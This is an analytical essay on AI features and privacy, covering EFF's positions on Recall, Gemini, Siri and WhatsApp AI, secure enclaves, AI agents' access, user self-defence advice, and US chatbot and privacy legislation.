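Signal closed this gap in May 2025. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that the Windows 11 app now marks its window as copyrighted video, using the same flag that blocks screenshots of films, so Recall captures only a blank rectangle. Signal had to use this workaround because Microsoft gave app developers no proper way to opt out. The flag can also stop screen readers and magnifiers from working for blind and partially sighted users, so Signal lets Ben turn the protection off after a warning. Ana has no control over whether he does.

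### Gemini, Siri and WhatsApp

In 2025 EFF examined how the AI features on Android phones and iPhones handle messages, mostly using WhatsApp, which is also end-to-end encrypted. It looked separately at composing a message and reading one that arrives. Composing usually sends the text to Google or Apple, while reading can happen entirely on the phone. EFF found the following:

| Feature | Composing a WhatsApp message | Reading notifications |
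|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | Google receives the text | Only with the user's permission; unclear what Google receives |
| Apple's Siri | Apple receives the text and the recipient's number | On the phone, according to Apple |
| Apple Intelligence | Not available for WhatsApp | Summaries made on the phone, according to Apple |

If a user tells Gemini to text Jason on WhatsApp that a secret meeting is off, WhatsApp encrypts the message to Jason, but Google already has the text. By default, Google may review the text and train on it, as with any other Gemini chat. If the user turns off the Gemini activity history, Google still keeps the text for 72 hours. EFF says Google stores such messages "forever" when the history is on, which seems too strong given the time limits King and colleagues found.

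Siri works in a similar way, as outside researchers confirmed. Apple told them that this was expected behaviour for apps that connect to Siri, and it says it keeps no transcript unless the user has agreed to help improve Siri. In both cases the company receives the text because the user dictated it to the company's assistant, so WhatsApp's encryption has not failed, but users may wrongly assume that the encryption covers the whole process. Signal does not offer the Gemini connection.

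Reading messages is more sensitive because other people wrote them. Gemini cannot see notifications by default, but a user can let it read, summarise and answer them, including those from Signal. EFF could not find an explanation of what Google then collects, and when it asked, Google replied only that it "builds technical data protections that safeguard user data" and uses data responsibly. EFF concluded that nothing technical stops Google from reading the notifications. Google's reply does not establish that, but it leaves open whether such a barrier exists, which is reason enough to ask for proper documentation.

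Apple was clearer, saying that when a user asks Siri to read out unread messages, the phone processes them itself and does not send their contents to Apple's servers. EFF found this assurance in a press release, but apparently not in Apple's ordinary documentation.

These findings describe the products as of 2025, and details may have changed. In its August 2026 guide, EFF still says it can be very difficult to work out which data Siri and Gemini process locally and which they send to a server.

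In 2025, a viral post falsely claimed that Meta's AI could read people's private WhatsApp chats unless they turned on a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy. EFF's *What WhatsApp’s “Advanced Chat Privacy” Really Does* (2025) explains that chats between people stay end-to-end encrypted whatever the setting. But if someone in a group types "@Meta AI" and asks a question, that exchange is not end-to-end encrypted, and Meta may use it for training.

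Advanced Chat Privacy turns off some of these AI features in a particular chat. It also stops participants from exporting the conversation and photos from downloading automatically. It is off by default, and any participant can switch it on or off unless a group's administrator has locked the settings. Ana could use it to keep Ben from using Meta AI in their chat, though he could turn it off again. It would not prevent a screenshot on his PC.

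### Protected cloud processing

WhatsApp can also summarise a chat by sending the messages to Meta's servers. Meta says it still cannot read them, because of a system it calls Private Processing. Apple has a comparable system for Apple Intelligence, called Private Cloud Compute, but Siri did not use such a system when EFF examined it.

Such systems rely on secure enclaves like the one that protects Recall's keys, but on the company's servers. The phone sends encrypted text to an isolated part of a server. The text is decrypted only there so that the model can answer, and the hardware is supposed to prevent anyone else, including the company's staff, from reading it. If it works, the user gets a larger model than a phone can run, and the company has no readable copy to train on or hand to the police.

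EFF says on its encryption campaign website that enclaves have repeatedly proved less secure than end-to-end encryption. It accepts that they make it much harder for companies to see the data, and it knew of no serious problem with the AI features built on them. The site gives no examples of broken enclaves, but The Register quotes Dray Agha of the security firm Huntress as saying that attackers have exploited flaws in Microsoft's enclaves to infer secrets. Meta has published two audits of Private Processing, along with the problems they found and its fixes.

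EFF is right that end-to-end encryption is a stronger protection than a secure enclave, but the two serve different purposes. End-to-end encryption lets a server deliver a message without being able to read it. A model has to read a message to summarise it, so if the model runs on a server, the text must become readable there. An enclave is a large improvement over ordinary cloud processing, but it gives an end-to-end encrypted conversation less protection than it had before, because the participants now have to trust the hardware and the company that runs it.

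Whether that is acceptable depends on what the user is summarising and whether they knew it would leave the phone. EFF therefore has a good argument for asking users first, even if the enclave is sound. EFF says AI built into a device should never have access to encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in.

### Permissions for each app

EFF wants phones to have an AI permission for each app, like the existing one for location. A user could then block the phone's AI from Signal and still let it summarise email. Gemini already has switches for individual apps, and an iPhone user can stop Siri from sending messages through WhatsApp. But Apple Intelligence was largely all or nothing in 2025, and the setting for Gemini's access to notifications was in a different menu from the one for its access to apps.

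EFF also asks for a mode that keeps all AI processing on the device, which Samsung already offers, and for documentation that explains what data each feature sends and where. The on-device mode would spare users from judging whether an enclave is safe, but it would not limit what the AI reads. Signal's jlund warns that a local model with enough access could scan a person's files and build a profile for advertisers, so the per-app permission would still be necessary.

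The permission became one of nine demands in Encrypt It Already, a campaign EFF launched in January 2026. Most of the others concern encryption itself, such as protecting WhatsApp backups by default. EFF (2026) says it contacted Meta, Apple, Google, Bluesky, Telegram and Ring beforehand, but mentions no reply from any of them. It has also asked the public to press the companies. Apple has a form for such requests, but EFF lists Google among the companies that offer no way to submit them.

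Signal wants developers to be able to refuse AI access to their apps. Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES* goes further and proposes a block that users could not override. That would protect people who never open their settings, and Signal's experience with Recall shows why developers want it. But a blind user may rely on an AI assistant to read messages aloud, and would be worse off if they couldn't override the block. EFF's version avoids this problem but protects only people who find the setting. Its opt-in rule for encrypted chats would fill much of that gap if companies adopted both.

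### AI agents

These questions become harder with AI agents, which use other software and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks for the user. To book a flight, an agent may need to check a calendar, find a confirmation code in the user's email and enter a name, address and card number on an airline's website. Each step requires access that a chatbot answering a question about flights would not need.

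EFF warns in its August 2026 guide that many agents need "complete and total access to your device", which can include encrypted chats and notes kept offline. Agents that operate the computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking, need this level of access. Others can work with less access. For example, a user can connect Anthropic's Claude Code to a note-taking app such as Notion through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI tools to other software. The agent can then use the notes without seeing the rest of the computer, but it may still have access to far more of them than the task requires.

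Connected accounts can also give more companies access to a user's data. The test version of Context Vault includes a server for this protocol, which could let outside tools such as Claude and the coding assistant Cursor read what the user has saved. If someone saves a medical letter in Microsoft's app and later asks another company's cloud-based AI about it, that company may hold a copy under its own retention rules, and police could ask that company for the letter. Microsoft has reportedly considered letting users control access app by app, but has not confirmed that it will.

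EFF also warns that an agent may upload something the user did not intend to share, or link accounts that a person keeps separate to stay anonymous. The agent may also have security flaws, and EFF cites the agent OpenClaw as an example. A flaw in an agent is more dangerous than the same flaw in a chatbot, because an attacker who takes control of the agent can use every account it has access to.

Signal's jlund makes a broader objection, that agents with sweeping permissions could break down the barrier between apps and the operating system, which every private messaging app depends on. 9to5Mac notes that Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has given a similar warning. Recall was an early example of the problem, but it only stored what appeared on the screen. An agent can also act on what it reads and send it to others.

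A per-app permission would help if it applied to every company's agents, not only the AI that came with the phone. But Ana would still depend on Ben, because if he connects his messages to an agent, he gives it her words along with his own. Fight for the Future proposes that any participant should be able to ban agents from a private conversation, with the ban on by default. That would give Ana a say, but Ben's device would have to enforce the ban, and he could still copy her message into a chatbot by hand.

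## EFF's advice to users and its demands on lawmakers

EFF's guide to AI tools is part of Surveillance Self-Defense, its series of online guides for users. It explains how to choose a tool in what amounts to four steps, but doesn't recommend a particular product.

EFF advises users first to find out which of their programs already use AI. It suggests listing all the software they use for sensitive work, because programs installed years ago may have gained AI features since. Grammarly began as a grammar checker and now collects and stores much of what its users type. Adobe Acrobat, a PDF reader, can send private documents to a server. Add-ons need a separate check because their makers may handle data differently from the main program's maker. Most programs list add-ons in the settings under a name such as "Integrations" or "Linked Apps", where users can revoke their access.

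The next step is to learn where the data goes. A program on the user's computer may still process data elsewhere. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, appears inside the desktop version of Word, but the processing probably happens on Microsoft's servers. Security certifications can also be misleading, because they may cover only the version a company sells to businesses.

EFF then advises users to consider the worst that could happen if someone broke into the company's systems. Leaked research on human rights abuses might harm someone, unlike a leaked summary of a television series. EFF wants people to weigh the danger against the benefit, but it does not rule out using AI for risky work.

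Finally, the user changes the settings or picks another tool. EFF recommends using chatbots without an account where possible, opting out of training, turning off personalised advertising and minimising the personal information entered. It also warns against using share links for chats, which often create a public page that may show the user's name. Some of these pages have appeared in search results.

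### Transcribing interviews with witnesses

Suppose a researcher has recorded interviews with people who saw soldiers beat prisoners, and wants them transcribed. The recordings contain the witnesses' voices, and probably their names and home towns. The worst outcome is that the soldiers' commanders identify the witnesses.

A researcher who uses a cloud tool uploads the recordings to a company. EFF expects a transcription company to keep the results until the customer deletes them. The company may also train on them or let staff review them. Even if the researcher opts out of training, a hacker could steal every interview at once, and the police could demand them from the company.

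A local tool such as OATS, one of EFF's examples, transcribes the recordings on the researcher's own laptop, so the transcription company has no copies to lose or hand over. Someone could still steal or seize the laptop, so the researcher should encrypt its disk. A local model may also be slow, or make more mistakes in a less common language, which means more checking against the audio. The extra work is worth it for these interviews, though the cloud tool would probably do for a public lecture.

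The main measures protect against different things:

| Measure | Training use | Storage by the company | Data breaches | Legal demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest mode | Depends on the company | Chat may remain, without an account name | Harder to link a chat to a person, unless the text identifies them | No account details to disclose, but perhaps an internet address |
| Training opt-out | Stops future training | Usually no change | No protection | No protection |
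| Temporary chat | Usually prevents it | Copy remains for days or weeks | Less to steal | Less to disclose, unless a court orders the company to keep it |
| Two-factor login | No effect | No effect | Stops a thief who has only the password, but not a break-in at the company | No effect |
| Local model | Prevents it | No copy, unless the model uses online tools | Only the user's device is at risk | Police need the device or the user's cooperation |

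### The limits of self-defence

Running a model locally gives the strongest protection against all four problems, but it requires the most skill and the most powerful computer. Someone hiding from an abusive partner may have neither, and may share a laptop with that partner. On breaches of company servers, EFF admits that "there is a limit to what you can do".

Following the guide also takes more work than most people will do, although a newspaper with security staff can keep up. EFF tells people to audit their add-ons frequently and to recheck how long temporary chats last, because companies change their terms. It concedes that users may struggle even to work out which company collects the data when one firm's AI runs inside another's program.

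Advice also cannot help people who did not choose the tool. The witnesses depend on the researcher's judgement, and an employee may have to use whatever transcription service the employer bought. Stanford HAI's *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024) proposes changing the default so that companies no longer treat data collection as normal.

California requires companies to obey an automatic opt-out signal, which EFF's browser extension Privacy Badger can send. People who install the extension no longer have to find the opt-out setting on every website. The signal covers the sale and sharing of data, but it does not stop a chatbot company from training on what people type.

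### What EFF wants in a privacy law

EFF calls for data minimisation, including in training data, and wants state and federal privacy laws to cover all corporate surveillance, whether or not it involves AI. Under such a law, a chatbot company would need a reason to keep a conversation, rather than leaving the user to find the setting that deletes it, as happens now.

EFF has criticized the SECURE Data Act, a bill that House Republicans drafted in April 2026. The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, or to use any personal data for a purpose they had not disclosed, but they could sell data and target advertisements until a person opted out. In EFF's *The SECURE Data Act is Not a Serious Piece of Privacy Legislation* (2026), Mario Trujillo objects to these defaults as weak and considers the bill's limits on data collection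 inadequate.

As Trujillo describes it, the bill would do little to limit training on users' chats. A company could apparently train on ordinary chats without asking if its privacy policy disclosed the practice, and none of the opt-outs he lists covers training. Chats about health might get more protection, depending on how the final text defined sensitive data.

EFF objects most strongly that the bill would not let people sue to enforce their rights and would override state laws. EFF wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, like the one in the federal health privacy law. The bill would override any state rule that "relates to" its provisions. EFF says this would end 21 state privacy laws and could affect the data-breach laws of all 50 states. IAPP's *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation* confirms that the draft would override the states' general privacy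 laws and contains no right to sue.

The bill's supporters want one national standard. Representative Jay Obernolte argues in Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* that clear rules would help businesses grow responsibly. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that small firms struggle with differing state requirements, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

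EFF should take Watts's point seriously, since it often argues that compliance costs help the largest companies. A federal minimum would not remove those costs if states kept adding their own rules. But Congress is slow to update privacy law. Its main statute on children's data dates from 1998, while state legislators have introduced dozens of bills on chatbots. A weak national standard that blocked state action could leave users without better protection for decades.

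Congress seems unlikely to settle the matter soon. In *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, Kerry (2026) judged that the draft had deepened the divisions blocking a bipartisan agreement. Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services, counted 49 federal privacy bills in September in *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026). The United States still has no general federal privacy law, so a chatbot user's rights depend largely on the state they live in.

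### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Without such a law, users depend on companies to refuse to help with surveillance, as Anthropic did in early 2026. It had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department and had said from the start that the military must not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January the department demanded unrestricted use, or, as Lawfare describes it, permission for "all lawful uses". When Anthropic refused, the department ended the contract, told its other contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

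EFF backed Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. On 24 March a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism. EFF also complained that "the state of your privacy is being decided by contract negotiations". It was glad that an executive had done the right thing, but did not think people's rights should depend on executives doing so.

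US agencies can lawfully buy location and browsing data from brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to turn those records into profiles of individuals. In its court brief, EFF gave the example of a person who visits a mosque's website, follows its social media accounts and carries a phone near the building during services. An agency could use AI to infer that the person belongs to the mosque. A contract that allowed all lawful uses might therefore allow a great deal of surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that fixing this is Congress's job. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data, but the Senate blocked it.

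This dispute was about how the government could use Claude, not whether it could read people's conversations with it, but EFF's argument also applies to chat logs. Companies can drop the promises EFF asks them to make about police demands. Even Anthropic, which has a good record on surveillance, changed its privacy terms when it switched to training on chats by default.

EFF's brief may work against the group's own legislative aims. In it, EFF argued that the First Amendment protects many of the choices made in developing and running a language model. AI companies could use the same argument against laws that regulate chatbots. A limit on how long a company keeps chats should survive such a challenge more easily than a rule about what its chatbot may write.

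### Scraping and copyright

AI companies also get personal data by scraping, or using software to copy large numbers of web pages. EFF defends scraping and considers AI training a fair use of copyrighted work. EFF's *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) argues that a model extracts statistical patterns from texts and does not replace the texts themselves. It cites *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a court found training on copyrighted books highly transformative. EFF has also opposed technical standards that would let websites signal that they refuse AI training.

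This is consistent with EFF's demand for limits on personal information in training data, because copyright usually protects the publisher rather than the person written about. Suppose a local newspaper reports a man's arrest and prosecutors later drop the charges. The newspaper owns the copyright, so it could license the article to OpenAI without asking him. A licensing rule would therefore earn the newspaper money without protecting the man's privacy. EFF lawyer Tori Noble argues in Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) that such a rule would also favour the richest AI companies, because few others could afford the licences. She prefers a general privacy law, partly because it would also apply to future technologies. Cory Doctorow, a special adviser to EFF, calls copyright "a clumsy tool at best" for such fights in Pluralistic's *How To Think About Scraping*.

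A privacy law might not help the man either, because such laws often exempt information already public. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three advocacy groups, excludes most information on open websites from its definition of personal data. Its training rules protect what people type into a chatbot but not what a scraper finds about them elsewhere. Under a law like this, a company could train on the arrest report, or on a forum post from 15 years ago in which a woman described her illness under her real name. If EFF is right about fair use, copyright would not stop the company either.

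The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Great Scrape* that scraping is hard to reconcile with many privacy laws, though they accept its value for web search, archives and research. Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) calls scraping for generative AI a mass invasion of privacy that makes the systems "unlawful by design".

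EFF has not answered this criticism well. In July 2026 it opposed a New York bill that would make operators of news-site scrapers identify themselves. It gave good examples of anonymous scraping, such as an investigation by the news site The Markup into how Amazon ranks its own products, but did not discuss people whose personal details appear on the pages that companies scrape. Yet in its brief for Anthropic, EFF had warned that AI can combine scraped data with government records and unmask anonymous writers.

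Lawmakers could resolve much of this conflict by regulating what companies do with the data after collecting it. Anyone could still copy public pages, but an AI company could not keep or train on health details about identifiable people. The Markup could still do the same investigation because it needed Amazon's rankings, not medical histories. AI companies would have to filter enormous amounts of text and would miss some personal details. EFF asks for limits on personal data in training, which could lead to such a rule, but it does not specify whether those limits would cover public web pages.

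### Age checks for chatbots

Many chatbot bills aim mainly to protect children. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). New York's legislature voted in June to ban companion chatbots for under-18s (*New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, Tech Times, 2026).

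In Congress, EFF has campaigned hardest against the GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill. The original version required chatbot companies to verify every user's age and bar minors from "AI companions". EFF argued that the definition was broad enough to include homework helpers and customer-service bots. Its main privacy objection is that companies cannot identify minors without checking adults too. Databases of identity documents attract hackers, and people without suitable documents lose access. EFF also warned that companies could link every conversation to a verified identity. Someone who can now ask about abortion pills in guest mode would first have to prove who they are, so the bill could remove a protection EFF's own guide recommends.

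The sponsors later narrowed the bill to chatbots that simulate emotional relationships, but raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. Companies could check ages through financial records or an age-verified account with an app store or phone system. EFF welcomed the narrower scope but still opposes the bill because these methods depend on a person's real identity.

EFF goes too far when it says no age check can be safe. If Apple or Google confirmed only that a user was an adult, the chatbot company would not need to see a passport. The user would still have to trust Apple or Google, but that is less risky than sending documents to every chatbot company. Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously.

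EFF has a stronger case against the CHATBOT Act, which would require companies to offer parents a "family account" with a full record of a teenager's conversations. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to senators, warns that hackers and people bringing lawsuits would want these records too. The New York Times case supports that warning. A teenager might also stop asking about abuse at home if the abuser could read the chat.

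In the same letter, EFF praised parts of the Youth AI Privacy Act that restrict using minors' chats for training, building profiles from the chats, and sharing them with other companies for training. EFF wants the same restrictions to cover adults, which would remove the need to check anyone's age.

The committee advanced four child-safety proposals on the day of EFF's letter, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had passed a separate package in June. Kimery (2026), in *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill*, thought the differences between the two chambers left the outcome uncertain.

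EFF accepts that some AI systems have had dangerous interactions with young people, including in cases of self-harm, and calls for better safeguards and action against bad companies. Privacy law alone would not stop a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal child, but EFF does not explain what the better safeguards should be.

The People-First Chatbot Bill is meant to protect both privacy and children. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, wrote it as a model for legislators. More than 70 organisations back it, though EFF is not on its list of endorsers. According to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026), legislators introduced versions in seven states and then, in July, in Congress.

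The model bill includes much of what EFF wants. It would ban training on minors' chats and require consent to train on adults' chats. Companies could not sell chats or use them to target advertisements, and people could sue for $5,000 per privacy violation. Governments would need a wiretap warrant to obtain chats, which is usually harder to get than an ordinary search warrant. The retention limit is much looser, at five years. It would change nothing for Anthropic users who allow training, but it would force companies that keep chats indefinitely to delete them.

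The bill proposed by Winters and colleagues would make companies switch off features that create an unreasonable risk of suicide, compulsive use or emotional dependence in minors. It would also make companies liable for injuries their chatbots cause users of any age, even if the companies had taken all reasonable care. The bill does not require anyone to show identification. Its rules for minors apply when a company knows, or should know from the circumstances, that a user is under 18.

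That standard is much better for privacy than checking everyone's age, but it would not fully satisfy EFF. EFF argues in its letter that duties towards minors push companies to check ages even when the law does not require it, and heavy damages would add to that pressure. The bill also requires a parent's consent before a company processes a child's chats, and lets each legislature set the age limit at 13 or 18. If the limit were 18, a 17-year-old would need a parent's permission to ask a chatbot about contraception, and the company would need some way to confirm that the person giving permission was a parent.
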